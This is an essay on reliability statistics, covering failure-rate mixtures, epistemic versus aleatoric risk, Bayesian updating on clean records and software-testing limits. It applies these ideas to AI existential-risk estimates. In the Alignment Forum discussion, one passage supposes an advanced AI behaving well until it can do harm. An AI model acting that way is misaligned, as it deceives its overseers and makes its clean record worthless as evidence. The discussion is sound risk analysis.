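Vaupel and Yashin apply this to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time. The decline suggests that each person becomes less likely to reoffend the longer they stay out of trouble, but it could also occur without any change in anyone's behaviour. If 80% of the prisoners were "incorrigible", with a constant hazard of 0.06 per unit of time, and 20% were "reformed", with a constant hazard of 0.01, the group's hazard would start at 0.05 and fall towards 0.01.

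Such patterns can also hide deterioration. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 95% of a population has a steadily rising hazard and 5% is immune. The population's hazard rises, then falls as immune members come to make up most of the survivors. Divorce rates also rise and then fall over the years of a marriage. Vaupel and Yashin note that this doesn't mean marriages are weakest after a few years, because the marriages at risk could be growing weaker all the time.

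*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000; first published in 1963) gives a real example, using the times between air conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. The failure rate for the whole fleet seemed to fall over time. When Proschan analysed each aircraft separately, he found that each had a constant failure rate, but the rates differed between aircraft.

He could do this because an air conditioner can fail many times, so each aircraft provided a series of failures. If the first failure is final, each system provides at most one failure time. A population of systems with different fixed failure rates can then produce the same data as a population of identical systems that improve with age. Ord says that telling them apart would require closely inspecting individual objects or repeating experiments on a single one.

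Suppose the maker of the batch machine runs every unit for fifty steps before selling it and discards those that fail. Only 0.06% of the units it sells will be defective. If it instead patched up the failed units and sold them with the underlying defect intact, 10% of the units sold would be defective, the same as without the fifty steps. If the units really did improve with use, the maker could sell them all.

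Ord uses the same mathematics to explain the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. He shows that the effect can arise even if each object's hazard stays constant, as long as hazards vary between objects, whereas Nassim Taleb, the essayist who popularised the idea, treats the effect as a sign of growing robustness. If the hazard is equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum K, the chance of surviving for a time t approaches 1/(Kt) for large t. An object that has already survived a long time therefore has about an even chance of lasting as long again.

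The effect can occur even if every object is wearing out. Ord finds that the survival curve still has a power-law tail if each object's hazard rises as a power of its age and the size of that hazard varies between objects. The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life. So a falling failure rate across a class of systems is poor evidence that the individual systems are improving, or even stable.

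### Exchangeable steps and de Finetti's theorem

All of this assumes that each system has a fixed failure rate, which nobody can observe directly. Around 1930, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that derives the fixed rate from a condition that is easier to judge. A sequence of steps is *exchangeable* if the probability of any pattern of failures depends only on how many failures it contains, not on when they happen. Failures on steps 1 and 2, for example, must be exactly as likely as failures on steps 3 and 90.

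Independent steps with the same risk are exchangeable. So are the steps of a batch machine that restarts after each failure, even though they are dependent. De Finetti showed that every infinite exchangeable sequence of this kind is what *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) calls a "mixture" of independent sequences. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) compares it to drawing a coin's bias at random and then flipping that coin repeatedly.

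To see why, suppose a very long record has N steps and K failures. If the order is irrelevant, every arrangement of the K failures is equally likely, so the first n steps are like n draws without replacement from an urn of K black balls and N − K white ones. If N is much larger than n, the lack of replacement hardly matters, and the steps are almost independent with a failure rate of K/N. Since K is uncertain, the overall result is a mixture over possible values of K/N. The approximation becomes exact in an infinite sequence.

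According to *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020), the share of steps that fail in an infinite exchangeable sequence converges to the rate in the theorem, and exactly one distribution of rates fits any given sequence. Such a system, if it keeps running after failures, therefore either never fails or keeps failing forever at some positive rate. If the order of the steps is irrelevant and they could go on indefinitely, everything that holds for mixtures also holds for the system, including the limit on survival and the comparison with a constant hazard.

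The theorem does not hold in general for finite sequences. The 100 nights on the bank's rota are exchangeable because the guards serve in random order, but they are like drawing every ball, without replacement, from an urn with one black ball. The correlation between two nights is therefore slightly negative. This is impossible in a mixture, where the covariance between two nights equals the variance of the failure rate, which is never negative.

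Exchangeability is too strong an assumption for many real systems, because wear, learning or clusters of storms make the order of events informative. It is most plausible when similar tasks arrive in no particular order and the system stays the same between them. If failure is final, nobody can check exchangeability directly, because it concerns what would have happened after the first failure. A rising hazard would rule it out, but a falling hazard could also have many other explanations.

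### Zero and almost zero

The limit of S(n) depends on the probability that the rate is exactly zero, and no finite amount of data can distinguish a rate of zero from one that is sufficiently small. A system with a rate of zero is certain to get through N steps without a failure. A system with a rate of ε gets through them with a probability of at least 1 − Nε. If ε is one in a billion, then even a million steps give at least a 99.9% chance that the two records will be identical. One failure would prove that the rate is not zero, but a record without failures can't prove that it is. (Such a record can still raise the probability of a very low rate, by an amount that depends on how plausible that rate was beforehand.)

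Suppose the "sound" units of the batch machine fail once in a billion steps. Their chance of failing within 1,000 steps is about one in a million, so the machine's survival probability still appears to level off at 90%. It stays close to 90% for millions of steps, then falls to 33% at a billion and 0.004% at ten billion.

Doctors face the same difficulty when a survival curve becomes flat, because some patients who seem cured may relapse later. Maller and colleagues report that the curve in Boag's data is nearly flat beyond 90 months after diagnosis, but that one woman died at 120.6 months. A later group of 286 breast cancer patients, discussed by Amico and Van Keilegom, is a more convincing example. Its curve levels off at about 60% and stays flat for roughly 2,770 days. Amico and Van Keilegom also rely on strong medical evidence, separate from the curve, that some breast cancer patients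 never relapse.

Formally, the study should last longer than any uncured patient could go without a relapse. If uncured patients have a constant hazard, as Berkson and Gage assumed, that time has no upper limit. The estimate of the cured share then depends partly on the assumed shape of the unobserved tail. Maller and colleagues warn that if patients are still relapsing when the study ends, it will be difficult to use a model to distinguish a cured group from one whose members will all relapse eventually.

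A known minimum for nonzero failure rates would solve the problem. In the batch machine, a unit's rate is either zero or 10%, so fifty steps are enough to identify its type with near certainty. In the 1990s Jeffrey Voas and colleagues proposed something similar for software. If every fault would cause failures at or above some known rate, enough tests without a failure would show that the software probably had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo object that engineers usually can't establish such a minimum, because it is hard to show by experiment that a very unlikely event is impossible.

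For a limited period of use, fortunately, the rate doesn't have to be exactly zero. It only has to be small compared with 1/n. For any ε,

S(n) ≥ P(p ≤ ε) × (1 − nε),

because a system with a rate of at most ε survives n steps with a probability of at least 1 − nε. Strigini and Povyakalo make a similar move when they replace fault-freeness with "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure rate close enough to zero for the period in question. If there is a 90% chance that a system's rate is no more than one in 100,000, it has at least an 89% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, whether or not a rate of zero is even possible. To get the same assurance for a million steps, an engineer would need to be 90% sure that the rate is no more than one in 100 million.

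## Epistemic and aleatoric risk: ignorance about a system and chance in its operation

In the batch machine, the 10% chance of a defect was a share of real units, which the maker could in principle have counted. Some systems don't come in batches. There is only one humanity, and the first AI system of a new design has no earlier units to compare it with. If someone gives such a system a 10% chance of having a latent flaw, the figure describes what that person knows, because the flaw is either already there or not. The mixture formula still applies, with degrees of belief in place of shares.

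*Aleatoric risk* comes from chance events whose outcomes are drawn again each time, while *epistemic risk* reflects ignorance of a fact that is already settled. "Aleatoric" means "relating to chance" and "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge", according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), and both ideas have a long history in the study of probability.

### Two meanings of "10% risk"

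Suppose an engineer tells the owner of a dam that it has a 10% risk of collapsing in the coming year. She might mean that a large flood would destroy it and that the river has a 10% chance of such a flood every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. Or she might mean that she is 10% sure the foundation has a crack that will bring the dam down within the year. If the owner only cares about the coming year, it doesn't matter which she means, because the dam has a 90% chance of surviving either way.

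After the first year, the two cases differ. If the risk comes from floods, the dam has an 81% chance of lasting two years, a 35% chance of lasting ten and a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. If it comes from a possible crack, the chance is 90% for all three periods. Surviving the first year rules out such a crack but does not reduce the danger from floods.

Real systems usually face both risks. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two often interact in engineering. Suppose the engineer gives the crack a probability of 9.9% and the flood a probability of 0.1% per year. The first-year risk is still 10%, and the dam has an 86% chance of lasting fifty years. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is only 33%, because the small annual flood risk accumulates. To extrapolate from a first-year figure, the owner therefore needs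 to know how much of it comes from each source.

Fox and Ülkümen (2011) find both epistemic and aleatoric risk in the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Uncertainty about whether he was there came mainly from missing knowledge, while uncertainty about whether the raid would succeed came mainly from chance. A second attempt might have gone better if a helicopter had broken down during the first, but no number of attempts would have helped if bin Laden had never lived there.

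### Probability and frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed separate terms for chance and ignorance. They suggested that both sides in a roughly 200-year argument over the meaning of probability were right but were using one word for two ideas. They used *frequency* for the outcome of a repeated experiment, even one that is only imagined, and *probability* for a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. Frequencies set the scale for probabilities. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce a number no higher than 632.

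Risk then depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in which someone put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching into the mailbox was safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick add that two rational people with exactly the same information should agree on the risk.

Their central device is the "probability of frequency". The probability that a coin will land heads on the next toss is a single number, but a forecast of the share of heads in 10,000 tosses is a curve showing how probable each share is. The average of the curve is the probability of heads on the next toss, but nobody can recover the curve from that average.

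A fair coin and a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. The probability curve for the long-run frequency of heads has one narrow peak at 50% for the fair coin, and spikes at 0% and 100% for the trick coin. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.1% for the fair coin and 50% for the trick coin. Similarly, if an analyst could replay the coming year many times with the same foundation, the dam would collapse in 10% of the replays if the danger is a flood, and in either none or all of them if the danger is a possible crack.

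Kaplan and Garrick concluded that a single number cannot adequately communicate a risk. Their reasons included the size of the possible damage and uncertainty about frequencies. The conclusion applies especially to long-run survival, which depends on the whole curve.

### Backups that share an unknown failure rate

Ignorance can also make separate events dependent in a calculation. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn that engineers may miss this dependence if they mischaracterize an uncertainty in their models. George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan described the problem for nuclear plants in a 1981 paper on pitfalls in risk calculations. Nuclear analysts now call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*, and guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covers how to handle it.

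Suppose a plant has two pumps of the same model, either of which can cool the reactor alone. The analyst is 90% sure that pumps of this model fail on 0.1% of demands, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 9.1%. The average is 1%. It is tempting to multiply 1% by 1% and conclude that both pumps will fail on one demand in 10,000. But if one pump has the high rate, so does the other. The correct probability is

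0.9 × (0.001)² + 0.1 × (0.091)² ≈ 0.00083,

or about one in 1,200, which is eight times as high. With three such pumps, the simple multiplication would understate the risk by a factor of 75.

If q is the unknown failure rate and m is its average, the probability that both pumps fail is m² plus the variance of q. Treating the failures as independent leaves out the variance, so the error grows as the analyst's uncertainty about q increases. Analysts who simulate a plant can avoid this error by drawing one failure rate per run and using it for every pump of the same model, because drawing a separate rate for each pump removes the correlation.

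Neither pump affects the other, and no shared event such as a fire need disable them both. As with the batch machine's steps, the dependence comes only from ignorance. (The correlation would vanish if the two pumps were of unrelated designs, so that learning about one revealed nothing about the other.)

The same ignorance has the opposite effect on a single pump that has to work every time. A pump with a known failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of never failing in 100 demands. If the rate is uncertain in the way just described, the chance is 81%. Shared ignorance therefore raises the estimated chance that a single system will last but lowers the estimated value of identical backups, so a safety case that depends on several layers of the same kind can look much better than it is.

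### Compounding a guess about AI

*The Role of Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty in Quantifying AI-Xrisk*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, corrects an example of mistaken compounding. Its author had previously argued that if running a certain AI system for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a chance of about 95%. The post withdraws that argument because it works only if the whole 5% is aleatoric.

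The author contrasts a lucky world, in which the system is completely safe, with an unlucky one, which the system destroys on the first day. Someone who gives the unlucky world a probability of 5% can run the system for any length of time without the total risk exceeding 5%. Surviving the first day would show that the world is the lucky one. The author does not find this reassuring in general, because an advanced system might behave well until it was in a position to do harm. The author also still gives a lot of weight to models in which a system has a roughly constant chance of *becoming* dangerous for every second that it runs.

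Several replies improved on the post's rule. One participant imagined a system that, when someone switches it on, has a 95% chance of turning out to have values aligned with human interests and a 5% chance of turning out unaligned. The outcome could be pure chance, but this happens only once, so the risk doesn't compound. After that, the outcome is fixed, and any remaining risk is epistemic.

Another reply showed that risk from ignorance can also compound. Suppose a system has exactly the right aims but is vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs that cause it to go wrong. If 1% of all possible questions are adversarial and nobody knows which, each new question carries a roughly independent 1% risk of failure, and the risk of at least one failure over a hundred questions is 63%. This is true even if nothing inside the system is random and its response to every question is fixed in advance.

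This is a good counterexample to the idea that epistemic risk never compounds. The user in that case is ignorant of many separate facts, one for each question, whereas the owner of the dam is ignorant of a single fact that matters in every year. What determines whether risk compounds is how many steps depend on the same unknown:

| | One outcome governs every step | Each step has its own outcome |
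|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of settled facts | Whether a dam has a crack | Whether each new question is adversarial |
| Chance | A random event when the system starts | A die rolled at every step |

Risk compounds in the right-hand column (aleatoric) but not in the left (epistemic). The adversarial case can also be partly epistemic. If the user doesn't know whether adversarial questions make up 1% of the total or one in a billion, the same unknown share applies to every question, and survival follows a mixture over the possible shares.

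The participant who imagined a system whose values are settled when it is switched on also pointed out that uncertainty about the model can *raise* an estimate. Someone who starts with a one-off risk of 5% and then gives 10% credence to the model with a 5% risk every month should put the five-year risk at about 14%. This is consistent with the rule that a mixture of fixed rates gives better survival than its average rate, because the starting model here has no compounding, so any credence in compounding raises the risk.

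One participant suggested estimating the probability that a system *ever* becomes dangerous during its planned operation, rather than its risk per second, because people should have much better intuitions about the former. For example, a risk of one in a billion per second amounts to 27% over ten years, and one in 100 billion amounts to 0.3%. Few people could say which per-second figure they believed, but many would have a view on whether the ten-year risk was nearer 27% or 0.3%.

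A response gave three reasons to keep some measure of risk over time. Many systems might become dangerous only after unreasonably long periods, operators might want to run a risky system briefly, and distant danger leaves time to prepare. These are fair reasons to estimate risk over several realistic periods, such as a month, a year and a decade, but they don't require a per-second figure or a constant one.

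### Estimates for a whole period

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the total risk from AI over a few thousand years. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does appear, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Humanity dies out or loses its autonomy only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. This figure already covers the whole period, so compounding it by the century would count the same risk more than once.

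Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that ignorance does not justify 50% for every layer. The best means of overseeing powerful AI may be other AI, which would work only if alignment had succeeded. If half of the possible oversight depends on alignment in this way, the chance that oversight works once alignment has failed drops from 50% to 25%, and the overall risk rises to 9.4%. (This is an increase of a half, not roughly a third as Grossi states.) Allowing for oversight that depends on a research ban brings the risk to 10.4%.

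As Grossi acknowledges, Cappelen and colleagues' formula can accommodate this because each probability in it is conditional on the earlier failures. Anyone who chose 50% after considering what a failure of alignment would mean for oversight has no reason to change it. Grossi's criticism applies to people who choose 50% because they have no information.

Grossi's other calculations undermine such estimates more. If ways of surviving that nobody has thought of form a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working, the risk halves to 3.1%. If they form four additional layers with a 50% chance each, it falls to 0.39%. The same attitude of indifference therefore gives anything from 0.39% to 10.4%, depending on how one divides the possibilities. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a number, or even a range, for the unknown survival stories.

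He describes the problem using the economist Frank Knight's distinction between *risk*, where the odds are known, and *uncertainty*, where they are not. This differs from the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic risk. For example, the identity of a card dealt face down from a well-shuffled pack is already settled but has known odds, while the next throw of a die with an unknown bias is a chance event with unknown odds.

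Kaplan and Garrick were more optimistic about unknown scenarios. They proposed adding an "other" category and estimating its frequency from the fact that, by definition, no such scenario has occurred so far. That is reasonable for nuclear plants, which have been operating for years. Extremely powerful AI has no operating record, so there is much less evidence for such an estimate. Because evidence is scarce, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers also use methods that don't ask experts for a probability.

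### Humanity's survival over many centuries

Some estimates of humanity's long-term prospects start from a risk per century. Suppose someone believes that the risk of extinction is the same in every century but isn't sure how large it is, and gives equal credence to 20% and 0.1%. The average is 10.05% per century, and compounding it over 50 centuries gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival. But humanity has a 95% chance of lasting that long if the true rate is 0.1%, and practically no chance if it is 20%. The correct answer for this person is the average of those two chances, about 48%, which is nearly a hundred times the compounded figure.

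The answer depends on what "equal credence" refers to. All three cases below have an average risk of 10.05% per century:

| How the two rates apply | Chance of surviving 50 centuries |
|---|---|
| One of them applies throughout, but nobody knows which | 47.6% |
| Each century has a fresh 50% chance of either | 0.5% |
| Each applies in exactly 25 of the centuries | 0.4% |

Survival is more likely than one would calculate from the average failure rate if the rate is constant but unknown, and slightly less likely if the rate is known but varies from century to century.

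In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman described the same effect in discount rates, which economists use to convert future benefits into present values. A discount factor shrinks by a fixed proportion each year, as a survival probability does under a constant hazard. Weitzman argued that if the right rate is unknown, economists should average the factors, not the rates. The effective rate then falls towards the lowest possible rate as the horizon lengthens. In the extinction example, the single rate that would give the correct survival probability is 10.05% for one century, 1.5% per century over 50 centuries and 0.24% per century over 500, and it approaches 0.1% over longer periods.

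Peter Sozou applied the idea to hazards in the same year, to explain why people and animals often discount delayed rewards steeply at first and more gently later. A delayed reward may disappear before it arrives. If the hazard is constant but unknown, and follows an exponential distribution with average k, the chance that the reward is still there at time t is 1/(1 + kt). This is the *hyperbolic* curve that psychologists use to describe such choices. With an average hazard of 10% per century, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is 17%, compared with 0.7% for a known hazard of 10% acting continuously.

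These calculations combine credences that have to be justified separately. The estimate of long-run survival depends almost entirely on the credence given to the lower rate. Reducing that credence from 50% to 10% lowers the chance of surviving 50 centuries from 48% to about 10%.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who assign enormous value to reducing existential risk tend to neglect how that risk accumulates. He criticizes, for example, Nick Bostrom's discussion of lowering humanity's total risk by one in 100 million. Thorstad replies that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to be extremely low. If that risk is constant, it can be no more than about two in a million.

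A critic objected that this assumes the risk is the same in every century, and proposed two stages instead. Humanity might have a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the following billion. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% would be enough to add one in 100 million to the overall chance of survival.

Uncertainty about the rate weakens Thorstad's inference further, because a small chance of very long survival doesn't require a low average risk. Suppose someone is almost certain that the risk is 20% per century, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is negligible. Their average risk per century is still about 20%, but they would put the chance of surviving a billion years at about one in a million, a hundred times Bostrom's figure.

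Thorstad accepted that a constant hazard is a reasonable approximation only if risk varies little between centuries. He added that averaging could overstate the value of the future if much of the risk comes early. This is correct for variation over time, but it doesn't answer the objection about a persistent rate whose value is unknown.

His scepticism about the *value* of reducing risk holds up better. In a simple model he uses, every century has the same risk and is equally valuable. Guaranteeing humanity's survival through this century would add exactly one century to its expected future, because its prospects at the end of the century would be the same as they were at the start. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future would grow from 4 centuries to 5, and at 0.1%, from 999 to 1,000. The gain is one century at either rate, so it is also one century for someone who doesn't know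 which rate is true.

An easy mistake is to multiply the average risk that the guarantee removes, 10.05%, by the average future of a humanity that is sure to survive this century, 502.5 centuries. This gives a gain of about 50 centuries, which is fifty times too high. As another participant in the dispute pointed out, the large risk and the long future belong to different hypotheses, so the gain cannot combine them.

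The gain would be much larger if the risk really were high now and low later. With a 20% risk this century and 0.1% in every later one, guaranteed survival through this century would add about 200 centuries. Writers on existential risk call this the "time of perils" view. It requires the danger itself to fall, which does not happen when the hazard falls only because survivors have learned that their rate was low all along.

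Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far, because on the usual account technology causes most of the risk, and it is advancing quickly. Supporters of the view can answer that the number of dangerous technologies to discover may be limited. The arithmetic of uncertain rates can't settle this disagreement about the future of technology.

### Whether the distinction depends on the description

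A common objection is that the distinction between chance and ignorance depends on how closely one looks. A die obeys the laws of mechanics, so a precise enough measurement of the throw would make the result predictable. A meteorologist can partly predict a flood that counts as chance in a table of annual averages. The Alignment Forum post concedes that there may be no intrinsic randomness, and that events may look random only relative to a particular set of models.

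Technical definitions don't remove the difficulty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. By that test, a crack that no instrument could ever detect would be aleatory, even though it already exists and affects the risk every year. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, published on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that popular definitions directly contradict one another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes the confusion to a division too coarse to cover all the quantities researchers want to discuss.

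One reply is that the classification matters only if it affects a decision. A report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory addressed the problem in a safety analysis whose model was deterministic, which made it hard to say which inputs should count as chance. It classified the uncertainties in different ways and checked whether the study's lessons changed.

To estimate survival, the analyst needs to know whether the same unknown affects many steps, not whether the world contains real randomness. Even if the weather were fully determined, learning that a flood will come this year would reveal very little about floods thirty years from now, while learning that the foundation is cracked would change the forecast for every year. Whether steps share an unknown depends on what the analyst already knows, as independence always does, but the question has an answer for a given state of knowledge.

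Evidence can sometimes help to separate ignorance about a system from chance in its operation. To estimate how hard the ground will shake in an earthquake, seismologists have often pooled records from many places and treated the differences between them as chance at any one site. Part of the difference comes from the local ground and the path the waves take, which stay much the same from one earthquake to the next. If shaking at a site varied independently across the full pooled range with each earthquake, a site near an active fault would eventually experience extreme shaking. Yet precariously balanced rocks still stand near the San Andreas fault in California. Their distribution suggests that the pooled method overstates chance and understates ignorance about each site. The error matters most for structures that will stand through many earthquakes.

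## What a record without failures shows

The balanced rocks near the San Andreas fault are evidence about past earthquakes because they have not fallen. A system's long run without failure is the same kind of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, its strength depends on how much more likely the clean record would be if the system had no flaw than if it had one.

### Updating on survival

Bayes' rule gives the flawed share of a batch's survivors as π(1 − q)^n / S(n). The same formula gives the probability that a one-off system is flawed after n clean steps, with π as the initial degree of belief in a flaw. The calculation is easier in odds, because each clean step multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − q. For the batch machine, the odds start at 1 to 9. Fifty clean steps multiply them by 0.9^50, or about 0.005, which gives the probability of 0.06% found earlier.

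The same record is much weaker evidence against a flaw that rarely causes failures. If q were 0.1%, fifty clean steps would lower the probability of a flaw only from 10% to 9.6%, and lowering it to 0.06% would take about 5,300 clean steps.

Someone who knows that a machine has a constant hazard of 1% learns nothing from its survival, because the machine is memoryless. Usually, though, people don't know which model applies. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be the dice machine or one picked at random from the batch. The probability that it is the dice machine falls from 50% to 49% after ten clean steps, 29% after 100 and 0.7% after 500. A long enough record is therefore evidence about which model applies, as well as about the flaw.

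One failure can matter far more than one success. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on inductive reasoning, compares how a failure affects two kinds of belief. Someone who starts out considering every success rate equally probable should give the next step a 99% chance of success after 100 successes, and 98% after 99 successes and one failure. But after the first failure, the hypothesis that the system never fails has a probability of zero.

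Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage because it matches what engineers do. When a product with a reputation for being fault-free fails, they normally take it out of service. They then fix the fault, show that the design was not to blame, or show that the fault causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable.

### A worst-case guarantee

To use Bayes' rule in full, an assessor needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, but few people have any basis for choosing these probabilities for critical software. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts tend to judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software expert sees comparatively few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

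*Conservative Bayesian inference* does not require a full prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs that she can defend, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives.

In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, the assessor states only P, the probability of fault-freeness. The prior therefore has a *point mass* at zero, meaning that it gives the single value zero a probability of its own. It spreads the remaining 1 − P over the nonzero rates, according to some unknown density f(q). After a clean steps, the probability of surviving b more is

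R = [P + (1 − P) ∫ (1 − q)^(a + b) f(q) dq] / [P + (1 − P) ∫ (1 − q)^a f(q) dq].

The denominator is the probability that the record is clean so far, and the numerator is the probability that it also stays clean for another b steps. P appears in full in both because a fault-free system survives any number of steps.

The worst prior has just two possible rates, zero and some q, because replacing a spread of rates with a single rate that fits the record equally well can only make the forecast more pessimistic. The worst q is an intermediate value, because a few steps without a failure would rule out a q close to 1, and a fault with a q very close to zero would hardly ever cause a failure.

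Suppose P is 50% and the future period is as long as the past one. Let x = (1 − q)^a, the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past period. Then

R = (1 + x²) / (1 + x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. R is then 2√2 − 2, or about 83%. If P is 90%, the expression becomes (9 + x²)/(9 + x), and its minimum is about 97%. For any P, the minimum over an equally long future is 2√P/(1 + √P).

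Strigini and Povyakalo apply this to a safety system in one model of car. Suppose someone was initially 50% sure that the system had no fault, and the whole fleet then ran for a year without a failure. That person should be at least 83% confident of another year without a failure, provided the fleet stays the same size. This minimum depends heavily on the person's initial confidence. If that was 1%, the minimum would be 18%, and if it was zero, there would be no guaranteed minimum.

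It also weakens as the forecast extends further ahead:

| Future use compared with past use | Guarantee if P = 50% | Guarantee if P = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Equal | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10 times | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 times | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 90% |

The guarantee falls back to the prior because the worst possible fault depends on the length of the forecast. With P at 50% and a future 100 times as long as the past, the worst fault had a 95% chance of staying hidden so far but has only a 0.5% chance of staying hidden over that future, so the record is almost no evidence against it.

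### Pessimistic priors with optimistic results

A cautious assessor might assume that any fault is probably severe. Strigini and Povyakalo show that this can backfire. In their example, a faulty system's failure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so a faulty system would fail half the time on average. If P is 50%, the risk on the first step is 25%, which looks very pessimistic.

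But after 1,000 clean steps, the chance of surviving 1,000 more is 99.95% under this prior, whereas the worst-case guarantee is 83%. Under the prior, a faulty system had only a 0.1% chance of having a failure rate below one in 1,000, and a fault with a much higher rate would almost certainly have caused a failure by now. In the extreme case, someone who believes any fault would cause a failure at every step will be certain after one clean step that there is no fault.

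Which prior is most cautious also depends on the quantity being estimated. The two-point prior gives the lowest probability of surviving the chosen future period, but Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using it to estimate anything else, such as the updated probability that the system has no faults.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, look for the worst case for the probability that software is fault-free. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance to a failure rate of zero, 30% to a rate above zero but below one in 10,000, and 20% to anything higher. In the worst case, the whole 30% belongs to a rate so close to zero that no trial would reveal it. The guaranteed probability that the software is fault-free then never exceeds 50/80, or 62.5%, however long the clean record. Zhao and colleagues found such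 results too conservative to be of much practical interest. They suggest that assessors examine the permitted priors and reject unreasonable ones, but only before seeing the test results.

### The limits of testing

An assessor with no prior belief that a system is free of faults has to show that its failure rate is low, which takes a great deal of testing. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives figures for a protection system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To be 99% confident that the system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, engineers need to see about 4,600 demands without a failure. A system that failed more often than that would have less than a 1% chance of passing the test, because 0.999^4,600 is about 1%. A limit of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 failure-free demands.

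The amount of testing required grows in proportion to the reliability demanded. Regulators require that critical flight systems have less than a one in a billion chance of failing per hour. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years on a single machine. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop also argues that testing can't in practice establish a low enough limit on the failure rate of avionics.

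*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a Bayesian calculation that assumes a prior in which all failure rates are equally likely. After a time T without a failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is then T/(T + t). A system that has run for a year without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another year and about a 9% chance of lasting another ten. High confidence that a system will survive a long period therefore requires a much longer record without failures.

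Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare three hypothetical products:

| Product | Uses over its lifetime | Failure rate per use | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 demands | 1 in 1,000 | 94% |
| Critical system in one type of airliner | 3.6 million flights | 1 in 10 million | 70% |
| Critical system in one model of car | 3 billion trips | 1 in a billion | 5% |

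Testing can give enough assurance for the reactor system, which seldom has to act. For the airliner, showing even the failure rate in the table with 99% confidence would take about 46 million flights without a failure, nearly 13 times as many as the whole fleet will ever make. A justified 90% probability of having no faults would give more assurance for either the airliner or the car than the failure rate in the table.

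Bertolino and Strigini recommend testing even products that are probably fault-free, in case they have a severe fault. The first Space Shuttle software had a bug with more than a 1% chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. Even a little realistic testing can reveal defects like these.

Standards bodies treat these limits differently. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data, on the grounds that those available at the time did not give trustworthy results.

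### When engineers remove faults as they appear

So far we have assumed that the system stays the same throughout the record. In practice, developers usually fix a fault once it causes a failure. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield published a bound for this case in 1996. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) explains and extends it.

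Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ per hour. The chance that it hasn't shown itself after t hours of use is e^(−λt), and otherwise someone has removed it. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at time t is therefore

λe^(−λt).

A frequent fault contributes little because it has probably gone, and a rare one contributes little because it seldom causes a failure. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. The contribution can therefore never exceed 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, and N faults together contribute at most

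N/(et).

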